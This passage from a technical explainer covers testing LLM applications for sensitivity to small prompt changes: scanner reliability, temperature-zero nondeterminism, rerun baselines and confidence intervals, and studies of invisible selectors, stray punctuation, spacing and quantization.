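Giskard 3 can run garak on the same application, but the invisible-character probe wouldn't replace the comparison that version 2 made. A developer could rebuild that comparison with the new library's components. Messiaen and Berenstein show how to write a test as a series of messages, with a small function that examines all the replies so far. The first message would be the plain question, the second would be the same question with carriage returns, and the function would compare the two replies. By default, the library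 passes the application only the newest message, so an application without a memory would treat the two as separate questions. An application that keeps the conversation history would have its first answer in that history when it generated the second, and might repeat it. For such an application, the developer would have to start a new conversation for each version of the question.

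## How far a scanner's finding can be trusted

In the earlier example, a scanner sent 100 questions with and without carriage returns and counted 14 answers as changed. The share of the application's answers that carriage returns change may still be higher or lower than 14%. Some of those 14 answers might also have changed if the developer had sent the plain question twice. A different 100 questions might have given a different count, and the scanner may have misjudged some pairs.

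### Why the same prompt can get two answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the program that runs the model always takes the most probable next token and the answer should therefore stay the same. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent multiple-choice questions from eight tasks to five models, ten times each, at temperature zero. GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 99.6% of the puzzles about the order of three objects, but for only half of the college maths questions.

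The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

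A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up the additions. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though other users' text doesn't enter the calculation.

The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from that word on. The researchers also compared one small model's answers to a set of maths problems across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch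 size. Over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere when the model calculated with a common 16-bit number format, but only 2.2% did with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

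Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the many parts of a graphics chip that work at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete, because the chip gives identical results for the same calculation when the batch stays the same. In a later experiment that supports the company's account, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one machine and sent it requests from eight senders at once. All 350 outputs were identical with the batch-independent software on, but the output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts when only that software was turned off.

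### How much current models vary

Suzuki also measured what a customer of a commercial service would see. The task was to read a medical device's documents and label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of 14 services five times in a day. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and service | Prompts whose label changed in five runs | Chance that two runs differ in label | Prompts whose text changed at all |
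|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 3.4% | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 4.6% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 8.1% | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | 14 | 10.3% | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 13.7% | 70 |

A scanner compares two answers per question, so the baseline for its change rate is the chance that two runs on the unchanged question give different answers. For GPT-6 Luna, that chance is above 10% on this task, so a test with Giskard's default limit would tend to report a problem even if it added no characters.

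Developers can't always reduce the variation by setting the temperature to zero. Eight of Suzuki's 14 services rejected the setting, and four more ignore it, according to Google's documentation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models don't support it either. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Reducing reasoning to the lowest setting didn't help in Suzuki's tests, where the number of prompts on which GPT-6 Luna changed its label through OpenAI's API rose from 14 to 42.

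These prompts were between 12,000 and 500,000 characters long, and many of the judgments were close. Answers to a short, clear-cut question should vary less. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well models turn a request into a command for another program, such as a search with the right settings. They sent each of 150 requests ten times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B switched between right and wrong answers on only one request, Llama 3.3 70B on three, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on four. The variation depends so much on the model and the task that a developer can't use a figure from another study.

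### Subtracting a rerun baseline

The developer can instead measure how often answers change without added characters by sending each plain question a second time and comparing the two answers with the same scorer and cut-off. The share that counts as changed is the rerun baseline. Suppose it is 5 of 100. Then carriage returns account for roughly 9 of the 14 percentage points in the change rate, which is below the scanner's limit of 10%.

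Simple subtraction works well only when the baseline is low. An answer that would have changed anyway can't show whether the added characters would also have changed it. If the two causes act independently, with a baseline *b* and a change rate *c*, the share of answers that the characters alone would change is

(*c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

In the example this gives 0.09 / 0.95, or 9.5%, which is close to the 9 points from subtraction. But if the scorer were so strict that it counted 80% of plain reruns and 90% of answers to the altered questions as changed, subtraction would give 10 points and the formula 50%. With a baseline that high, it would be better to replace the scorer.

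Without a rerun of the unchanged prompt, a change rate is only an upper limit on the effect of the added characters. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of small changes to prompts, used one run per version of each prompt, so it presents its results as upper limits. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured variation with both repeated and slightly altered prompts. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave a distinct output in about 24% of runs when the same prompt was repeated and 57% when the prompt was slightly altered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Altering the prompt clearly increased variation in both models, but a good part of the variation occurred without it. These figures include any difference in the text, so they don't measure how often the substance changed.

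The baseline has to come from the same service and time as the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its output on 31 of Suzuki's 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs within each day, yet one or two prompts got a different label on the second day. A scanner that sends all the plain questions first and all the altered ones later could mistake this drift for an effect of the added characters. Sending the plain question, its repeat and the altered version one after another would be safer.

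Caching can also spoil the comparison. Some applications store their answers and return the stored one when a question is repeated. The rerun would then match the first answer exactly, while the question with carriage returns would count as new and get a fresh answer. The baseline difference would be zero and every chance difference would look like an effect of the added characters, so the developer has to turn caching off for the test.

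### What a hundred questions can show

Even without any variation between runs, 14 changes in 100 questions don't fix the change rate at 14%. If the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, a 95% interval shows which underlying rates fit the result reasonably well. A common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p* and the number of questions *n*, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

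The interval runs from about 8.5% to 22% for the 14 of 100 answers that changed after carriage returns, and from about 3% to 12.5% for the 6 of 100 that changed after backspaces. Both intervals include the scanner's limit of 10%, so either underlying rate could be above or below it, but the scanner reports only the carriage returns. An application with an underlying rate of 8% would exceed the limit in nearly one scan out of five.

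The baseline of 5 in 100 is uncertain too. If the five questions that changed on a rerun were all different from the 14 that changed with carriage returns, the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. By a stricter calculation for small numbers, a split this uneven would have about a 6% chance of occurring if the characters had no effect. The developer has reason to suspect carriage returns, but the evidence is weak.

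More questions help, but the number needed depends on what the developer wants to find out. The next table shows how many would give a clear answer four times out of five if the rates in the example were the true ones.

| What the developer wants to know | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Do carriage returns change more answers than a rerun does (14% against 5%)? | about 170 |
| Is the change rate of 14% above the limit of 10%? | about 480 |
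| Is the difference of 9 points below a limit of 10 points? | about 13,000 |

The comparison with a rerun takes the fewest questions to settle and is the most useful, because it shows whether the added characters have any effect. Finding out whether that effect is just above or just below 10 points is hardly worth 13,000 questions, since little depends on the answer.

None of this helps if the questions are poorly chosen. Testing a hundred versions of the same question about refunds would give a narrow interval for refunds but little information about customers' other questions.

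To find out which of the 14 answers changed because of the carriage returns, the developer can repeat those questions, say five times without the characters and five times with them, for a total of 140 requests. If a question gets one answer all five times without the characters and another answer all five times with them, it is very probably sensitive to them. The change rate in these repeats can't replace the original one, because the developer picked these questions for having changed once.

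The same caution applies when a developer compares two scans, such as those from before and after an edit to the instructions. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count things in pictures, treats two single runs as different only if the gap between them is larger than about 1.96 × *σ* × √2. Here *σ* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of repeated runs, and √2 allows for the fact that both runs vary. If repeated scans of an unchanged application had a spread of 2 percentage points, the threshold would be about 5.5 points, so a fall from 14% to 10% after the edit could easily be chance.

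### Changes that a similarity score misses

A scanner can also pass an answer whose meaning has changed if almost every word is the same. Suppose the support chatbot first answers, "You can cancel within 30 days for a full refund." After the carriage returns are added, it writes 90 instead of 30, or "can't" instead of "can". A customer who relied on either changed answer could lose money.

As with "no app available", changing one token barely lowers the BERTScore. The sentence has eleven tokens, counting the full stop. If the ten unchanged tokens have a similarity of 0.97 and the two numbers have a similarity of 0.77 (invented but plausible values), the score is (10 × 0.97 + 0.77) / 11, or about 0.95. That would pass under even the strictest reading of Giskard's cut-off. Even if the old and new tokens had no similarity, one replacement could pull the average below 0.8, the more likely cut-off,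 only in an answer of five tokens or fewer.

Developers have other ways to compare two answers. The table shows what to expect from three methods when they work as intended.

| New answer | Same in substance? | BERTScore | Comparing only the number of days | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can cancel within 90 days for a full refund. | no | unchanged | changed | changed |
| You can't cancel within 30 days for a full refund. | no | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
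| We refund you in full if you cancel in the first 30 days. | yes | may count as changed | unchanged | unchanged |

The simplest alternative is to ask questions that have a short, exact answer, such as a number or the letter of an option, and compare only that. This removes most false alarms caused by wording. In Atil and colleagues' study, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 99.6% of the puzzles, but its full text was identical all ten times for only 36.8%. However, a program must first find the short answer in the reply. Atil and colleagues warn that their program relied on many hand-written rules, and in Suzuki's tests at the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna reached the length limit before giving a readable answer in 53 of 1,400 calls. The method also misses changes in the rest of the reply. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts but based its judgment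 on a different passage of the documents on 23.

An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If each answer follows from the other, they agree in substance. This test handles differences in numbers and negations much better than an average over tokens does. But if one answer adds a harmless detail, such as where to find the cancel button, it no longer follows from the other answer, and the test may count it as changed. Long answers with several claims are harder to compare, and the entailment model also makes mistakes.

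A developer can also use a general language model as a judge, asking it whether the two answers would lead a customer to do the same thing. This question is the closest to what the developer wants to know, and the instructions can specify that wording doesn't matter but numbers and negations do. But the judge can be wrong. Two studies from Fujitsu Research examine how often scanners' judges are wrong, although both cover judges that look at one reply at a time.

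### Two tests of the scanners themselves

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval in the versions available in late 2024. The researchers ran each scanner on Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, with roughly 5,000 prompts in total. Most of the prompts were meant to make the model produce something it shouldn't. To check the scanners' verdicts, the researchers labelled 1,045 replies by hand. They left out any reply that was open to interpretation, so the scanners are probably less accurate on the full range of replies than on this sample.

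In the worst case, garak's judge misclassified 37% of the prompts that had made the model fail. Many of garak's judges look for fixed strings, and one missed a reply because its string included a colon that the model had left out. Judges based on language models made fewer errors overall, but they sometimes applied their instructions incorrectly.

The researchers sorted Giskard's tests into two groups. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four models.

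| Group of Giskard tests | Prompts | Failures that Giskard reported | Margin of error of its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around the model's restrictions | 90 | 7.8% to 56.7% | 3.1% to 12.6% |
| Context and continuation, such as stereotypes or implausible claims | 100 | 16% to 40% | 0.2% to 15.6% |

These figures don't show how reliable the character test is. The paper puts that test in the second group in its main text but in the first group in its appendix, and both groups pool it with several other tests. The character test also isn't in the appendix's list of Giskard tests whose replies the researchers labelled. The paper's favourable verdict on Giskard's judges concerns the ones that use a language model, while the character test uses BERTScore.

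In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at garak. They compared the verdicts of garak's own judges, which mostly follow fixed rules, with those of a language model, Grok 4.1, on about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies from three newer models. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 test categories, and on more than half in six of them. Because the replies were the same, only the choice of judge could explain these differences.

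For those 22 categories, the researchers asked another language model, GPT-5.2, to check the verdicts. Garak's own judges agreed with it 72% of the time, Grok 4.1 did so 89% of the time, and a majority vote among three language models did so 88% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which itself matched one researcher's labels on 93% of 200 replies. Garak's rules did better than Grok 4.1 in four of the categories. Using Grok 4.1 for every category added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

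Erez and colleagues calculate that the reported failure rates can be off by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the judge. The margin for each judge is the share of its verdicts that differ from GPT-5.2's. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the errors point the same way, when in practice false alarms and missed failures partly cancel out.

The percentages can't be transferred to a test that compares two answers, but the arithmetic can. If a scorer misjudges 10% of the pairs, a reported change rate of 14% could stand for anything from 4% to 24%. Suppose instead that the developer knows more about the errors, namely that the scorer flags 5% of the pairs that agree in substance and misses 30% of those that don't. The true rate is then

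(0.14 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30)

or about 14%, the same as the reported one. But of the 14 reported answers, about four haven't really changed, and about four that have changed aren't on the list. Someone who only wanted the rate would be fine, while a developer who went through the list to repair the application would waste time on some answers and never see others.

Erez and colleagues' first step is also easy to copy. A developer can save the pairs of answers from one scan, score them with BERTScore and again with a language model, and look at the pairs where the two scores conflict. The application doesn't have to answer any question again. With 100 questions, a developer can do even better by reading all the pairs, including the ones that passed, which wasn't practical for 23,000 replies.

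## Experiments that insert characters throughout the question

A scanner detects a changed answer by comparing two replies. Researchers who use problems with known answers can instead count how many a model gets right with and without the added characters. Zhuo and colleagues did this by putting one, two or three variation selectors after every character of a problem. They released the study in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The figures below come from the revised version, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, which was accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

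The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. One is to find how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. The problem's text has 104 characters, so the researchers added 104, 208 or 312 invisible selectors. A tokenizer would normally turn the clean text into roughly 25 tokens, but it produces at least 208 when one selector follows each character.

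Before each problem came a short instruction, without selectors, to give a whole number in a set format, which made the answers easy to score. The models ran at temperature zero. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 12 of the 14 models. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the learned values it computes with. "Thinking" means the model wrote out long reasoning before it answered, as DeepSeek-Reasoner also does.

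| Model | No selectors | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 53.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
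| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 15.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The paper's table is a better source for these figures than its text, which attributes the 57.5% for Qwen3-30B to three selectors instead of one.

Chance can't explain such large drops in accuracy. With about 1,300 problems, each figure has a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points. Variation between runs has little effect on the total because it makes some answers right and others wrong. The drops also give a minimum for the share of answers that changed. With one selector per character, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B in thinking mode fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, so at least 38% of its answers must have changed.

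All but the smallest models did almost equally well on clean text, but scores differed enormously once the selectors were added. The researchers suggest the method as a cheap way to make cheating in online exams harder, but not to prevent it entirely. It would work against Llama 3.1 70B, but a candidate using DeepSeek-Reasoner would still get 70.6% of the answers right with three selectors per character. Some of the gap between model families may be due to the language of the instruction, which was Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen and English for Llama.

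Even the lightest version of the test inserts one selector per character, far more than the one or two that someone might pick up by copying a sentence with an emoji. The study tests no smaller number except zero, so it doesn't show how many selectors it takes before a model's accuracy starts to fall. It also covers only mathematics and code generation. One misread number can make the answer to a maths problem wrong, whereas a support chatbot could misread several words of a question about a mobile app and still answer it correctly.

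All the models in the table came out in 2024 or 2025. The most capable ones did much better than the others, so a frontier model from 2026 would probably do better still, but we can't confirm that from these results.

### What makes the loss larger

Larger models usually did better, although the paper's claim that they consistently did so is too strong. With one selector per character, Qwen3-235B solved 66.3% of the problems and Qwen3-0.6B solved almost none. But Qwen3-14B solved fewer than the 8B and 4B models, and the gap between the 14B and 8B models is too large to be due to chance. Size also can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B did so much worse than Qwen3-30B.

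The inserted characters reduced accuracy much more in longer texts. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game player before each problem, in versions of about 50, 90 and 210 words. On clean text, the story made almost no difference to Qwen3-30B, which still solved 93.2% of the problems with the longest version. When the story and the problem both had one selector per character, its accuracy fell from 43.4% without a story to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the story grew. The researchers didn't test a noisy question after a long clean text, which would be closer to a support chatbot whose instructions and documents are clean.

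The variety of the selectors mattered too. Unicode has 256 of them, and the main experiment picked one at random each time. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the researchers used the same selector throughout, but only 2.2% when they drew from all 256. They don't specify how many selectors followed each character in this comparison, but 2.2% is far too low for one selector per character. Both conditions added the same number of characters, so that number can't explain the difference. The model seems to ignore a constant pattern much more easily than a changing one.

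Outside the laboratory, a faulty program that inserts characters into a customer's text would probably insert the same one repeatedly. The 67.1% figure is a better guide to the risk in that case than the much lower figures in the main table.

### The odd result with the letter A

The researchers also replaced the selectors with a visible capital A. One A after each character did more harm than two, although they had expected more noise to be worse, as it had been with the selectors. With one A per character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems.

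This happens because the tokenizer merges the A with neighbouring letters, which it doesn't do with a selector. In "tAhAeA", the letters of "the" can end up in tokens such as "Ah", and the model can't skip the A without losing the letter merged with it. To check this, the researchers forced the tokenizer to give every character its own token. The odd result disappeared, and one A did less harm than two.

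The paper doesn't explain why two As were easier to handle under ordinary tokenization. The tokenizer may have merged the As with each other, which would leave more of the problem's own letters alone.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that visible noise does more harm than invisible noise. The fair comparison is between the letter A and a single repeated selector, because both are constant patterns. Apart from the merged tokens, they describe the effects of the two as similar, so visibility itself may not matter much.

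### Broken words or noise

The selectors could lower accuracy by breaking up words or by filling the gaps between letters with meaningless tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the models problems without selectors, split into one character per token. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on these problems with the percentage when one selector was added per character.

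| Model | Clean text, normal tokens | Clean text, one token per character | One selector per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 0.5 |

In the larger models, most of the loss came from adding the selectors. Llama 3.1 70B lost 83.6 points in all, 5.3 from breaking up the words and 78.3 from adding the selectors. Qwen3-30B lost 50.7 points, of which 2.7 came from breaking up the words. The smallest model, however, lost 35 points from breaking up the words alone.

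The subtraction may attribute to the noise alone a loss that needs both the noise and the splitting of words. A model may recognise "t", "h", "e" as a word only when the three letters are next to each other. Selectors that separate the letters would then do harm because the word is already in pieces.

The researchers also cut each word at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e". This reduced accuracy even less than splitting words into characters. Qwen3-30B solved 93.5% of the problems and Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.2%. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) supports this result with a much wider set of tasks. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance with randomly chosen tokens and up to 90.8% with one token per character.

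Large models can handle words split into unfamiliar tokens rather well. They have much more difficulty when meaningless tokens lie between the useful ones, or when a single token mixes useful and meaningless characters. These results qualify the common explanation that added characters cause trouble by splitting words into unfamiliar tokens.

Models and people also struggle with very different changes to a text. When Zhuo and colleagues shuffled the letters in every word of three or more letters, the text became almost unreadable to people, but Llama 3.1 70B still solved 35.8% of the problems. It solved only 10.0% with one selector per character, which a person wouldn't notice. Of the four kinds of typing error the researchers tested separately, inserting a random letter did the least harm and deleting one did the most, probably because an insertion leaves all the original letters in place.

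The researchers also took two measurements inside the models. One was of attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. Many components, called heads, do this in parallel, and some heads in Qwen3-14B drew mainly on the visible characters. The researchers take this as a sign that the model filters out the noise. But they measured it with three selectors per character, where Qwen3-14B solves only 0.3% of the problems, so these heads may help but clearly aren't enough for the model to answer reliably.

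For the other measurement, the researchers compared the numbers a model computes at the ends of words in the clean text with those it computes at the same points in the noisy version. The two sets of numbers became less similar further into the text. A fixed rule for skipping selectors would work equally well throughout a text, so the model probably relies on something less exact. The drop in similarity also fits the finding that models do worse on longer texts.

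### Copying the problem out first

Qwen3-30B often began its reply by writing out the problem in clean text without being told to. Zhuo and colleagues had the same model sort the replies by whether they contained a clean copy and whether that copy was correct. The table shows the results for one selector per character, with thinking mode off.

| What the reply contained | Share of replies | Correct answers among them |
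|---|---|---|
| A correct copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
| A faulty copy | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

In one example from the paper, a faulty copy of the robe problem turns the robe into a robot, the bolts into balls, and the white fiber into half a red ball. The model adds 2 and 0.5, reasons that the answer must be a whole number, and gives 2 instead of the correct 3.

The researchers combine the two groups with copies, which gives 49.6% correct answers, and conclude that attempting to copy the problem is associated with solving it. The separate figures show this association only for correct copies. With a faulty copy, the model did slightly worse than with no copy. Even a correct copy might not be the cause of success, because a problem that the model can read well is easier both to copy and to solve.

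A trial that varied the prompt gives better evidence. One version included a notice that the problem contained invisible, meaningless characters and an instruction to remove them before answering. Another included one solved example that began by rewriting the problem without the characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and prompt | One selector per character | Two | Three |
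|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, standard prompt | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, told to clean the text | 66.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, shown an example | 78.8 | 20.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, standard prompt | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to clean the text | 16.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, shown an example | 50.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

With one selector per character, telling the models to clean the text helped, and showing them an example helped much more. The example helped Llama more because it then wrote out a copy in every reply, compared with only 27% of replies when it was told to clean the text. The small gain from the instruction therefore doesn't show that copying is useless to Llama. The instruction also warned the models about the noise, which could account for part of the gain.

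With three selectors per character, instructions to write down the problem made little difference because Qwen3-30B could no longer read the text. It tried to copy nearly every problem, but only about 5% of its copies were correct.

For one selector, the sorting model classified 82.2% of the replies after the instruction as containing a correct copy. Qwen3-30B solves 94% of the problems on clean text, so those replies alone should have given an accuracy of about 77%, but overall accuracy was 66.0%. Either the sorting model accepted some faulty copies, or the noise in the original text still interfered after Qwen3-30B had written a clean version.

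In its copies, Qwen3-30B wrote "the" as a single token instead of copying t, h and e one by one, even when the researchers split the clean text in the example into single characters. It must therefore have recovered the word before writing it. The researchers think copying helps the model reconstruct the problem as a whole, not make out individual words. For an application, a program that deletes the selectors beforehand would be simpler and would make no copying errors.

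### Stray punctuation and compressed models

A few misplaced characters are closer to what people type. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 kinds of small change common in online messages. One inserts punctuation marks or digits at random places, so that "France" might become "Fra!nce". The researchers made either 4 or 16 changes to each question. Sixteen extra characters are still a lot for a question as short as "What is the capital of France?", which has only 30.

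Their main concern was quantization, which compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model takes about 15 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter and less than 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Companies that run their own models often quantize them to save memory, and it would be a problem if stray characters disrupted the compressed models more easily.

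Each test used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection. The next table gives the uncompressed models' average accuracy, in percent, over all 15 kinds of change.

| Model | Original questions | 4 changes | 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9 | 38.4 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 51.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8 | 70.6 | 50.3 |

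As in the experiments with selectors, the largest model was the most stable. Llama 3 70B lost only about 2 points with 4 changes, while the 1B model lost more than 40% of its correct answers.

The paper prints no accuracy numbers for inserted punctuation and digits alone, only points on a chart. Its averages are a poor substitute because they also cover deleted letters, swapped words and words translated into other languages. The standard deviation for Llama 3 8B with 16 changes is 15.6 points, which suggests that some kinds of change did far more harm than others.

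Five versions of Llama 3 8B compressed to 4 bits stayed close to the original model's accuracy under the 15 changes. Compression below 4 bits was riskier. Models at 2 bits generally did much worse, although one method produced a 3-bit version of Llama 3 70B that was about as accurate as the 4-bit one.

Ayadi and colleagues also claim that quantization makes models more robust to such changes. Their evidence is that the uncertainty estimates of several 4-bit versions separated wrong answers from right ones better than the full model's did. But those versions didn't answer more questions correctly than the full model. Better uncertainty estimates can help if an application passes doubtful questions to a person, but they wouldn't stop a stray exclamation mark from changing the answer.

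Compression can help accuracy indirectly, because the memory it saves leaves room for a larger model. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fits into the same 15 gigabytes as the 8-billion-parameter version at 16 bits. When the researchers compared Llama models that use the same amount of memory, the 4-bit ones were the most accurate on the altered questions.

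## Experiments that change a single separator, space or punctuation mark

Accidental additions to a prompt are often a single character, such as a space at the end. Developers make equally small changes on purpose, such as writing a label as "QUESTION-" instead of "Question:". Several studies have measured how much such details matter, and their results differ on how sensitive the more capable models are.

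### Two early studies

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the format of a prompt but not its wording. They changed the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator between a label and its text, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of the options, for example from (A) to [A] or to Roman numerals. They tested GPT-3.5 and five open models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks of 1,000 questions each.

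For each task, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every Llama 2 model. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. A wider search through 320 formats with GPT-3.5 gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

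Changing the format could even change which of two models scored higher. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

Two of these formats usually differ in several details, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a single space. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested that effect in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. They ran GPT-3.5 at temperature zero on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is sarcastic. Then they repeated the test with one space added at the start of each prompt, and again with one space added at the end. Each time, more than 500 answers changed, or about 5%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the start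 and 78.4% with the space at the end.

Salinas and Morstatter list no rerun of the original prompts for comparison, so 5% is an upper limit on the effect of the space. They also ran Llama 2, but its software removed spaces from both ends of the prompt, so the model received the same tokens with or without them.

### How answers can change while accuracy stays level

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions, then asks them again with a space at the end.

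| | Right with the space | Wrong with the space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the space | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong without the space | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 79%, but at least 15 answers changed. Eight right answers became wrong and seven wrong ones became right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. More answers may have changed, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to some of the 13 questions it got wrong both times.

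The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-3.5, where the space at the end changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers but reduced the number of correct answers by only about 20.

Someone who runs a benchmark wants to know how good a model is on average, so the loss of one point matters. An even split such as 8 against 7 is no evidence that the space makes the model worse. But a customer of the support chatbot asks only one question, so the 15 changed answers better show how much a stray space can matter to them. If the space makes the chatbot give that customer the wrong refund period, another customer's improved answer doesn't help. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) argue in *POSIX* that when two models do equally well on standard benchmarks, users generally prefer the one that is less sensitive to the prompt. Those benchmarks mostly don't measure sensitivity.

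*Brittlebench* turns the distinction into a formula. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers a question correctly with a given version of the prompt and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of *Y* over all questions and versions has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(item) + *V*(prompt)

The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second measures how often the answer to the same question switches between right and wrong. A question that the model answers correctly in a share *q* of the versions contributes *q*(1 − *q*), and *V*(prompt) is the average of these contributions over all questions.

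In the example, 15 questions have *q* = 0.5 and contribute 0.25 each, while the other 85 contribute nothing, so *V*(prompt) is 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.0375. The model is right 79.5% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.795 × 0.205, or about 0.163. The switches account for 23% of the variance even though accuracy moved by only one point.

The shares measured in *Brittlebench* are about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They include the effects of any variation between runs, and of typing errors and rewording, which change a prompt more than a single space does.

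### The mark between two examples

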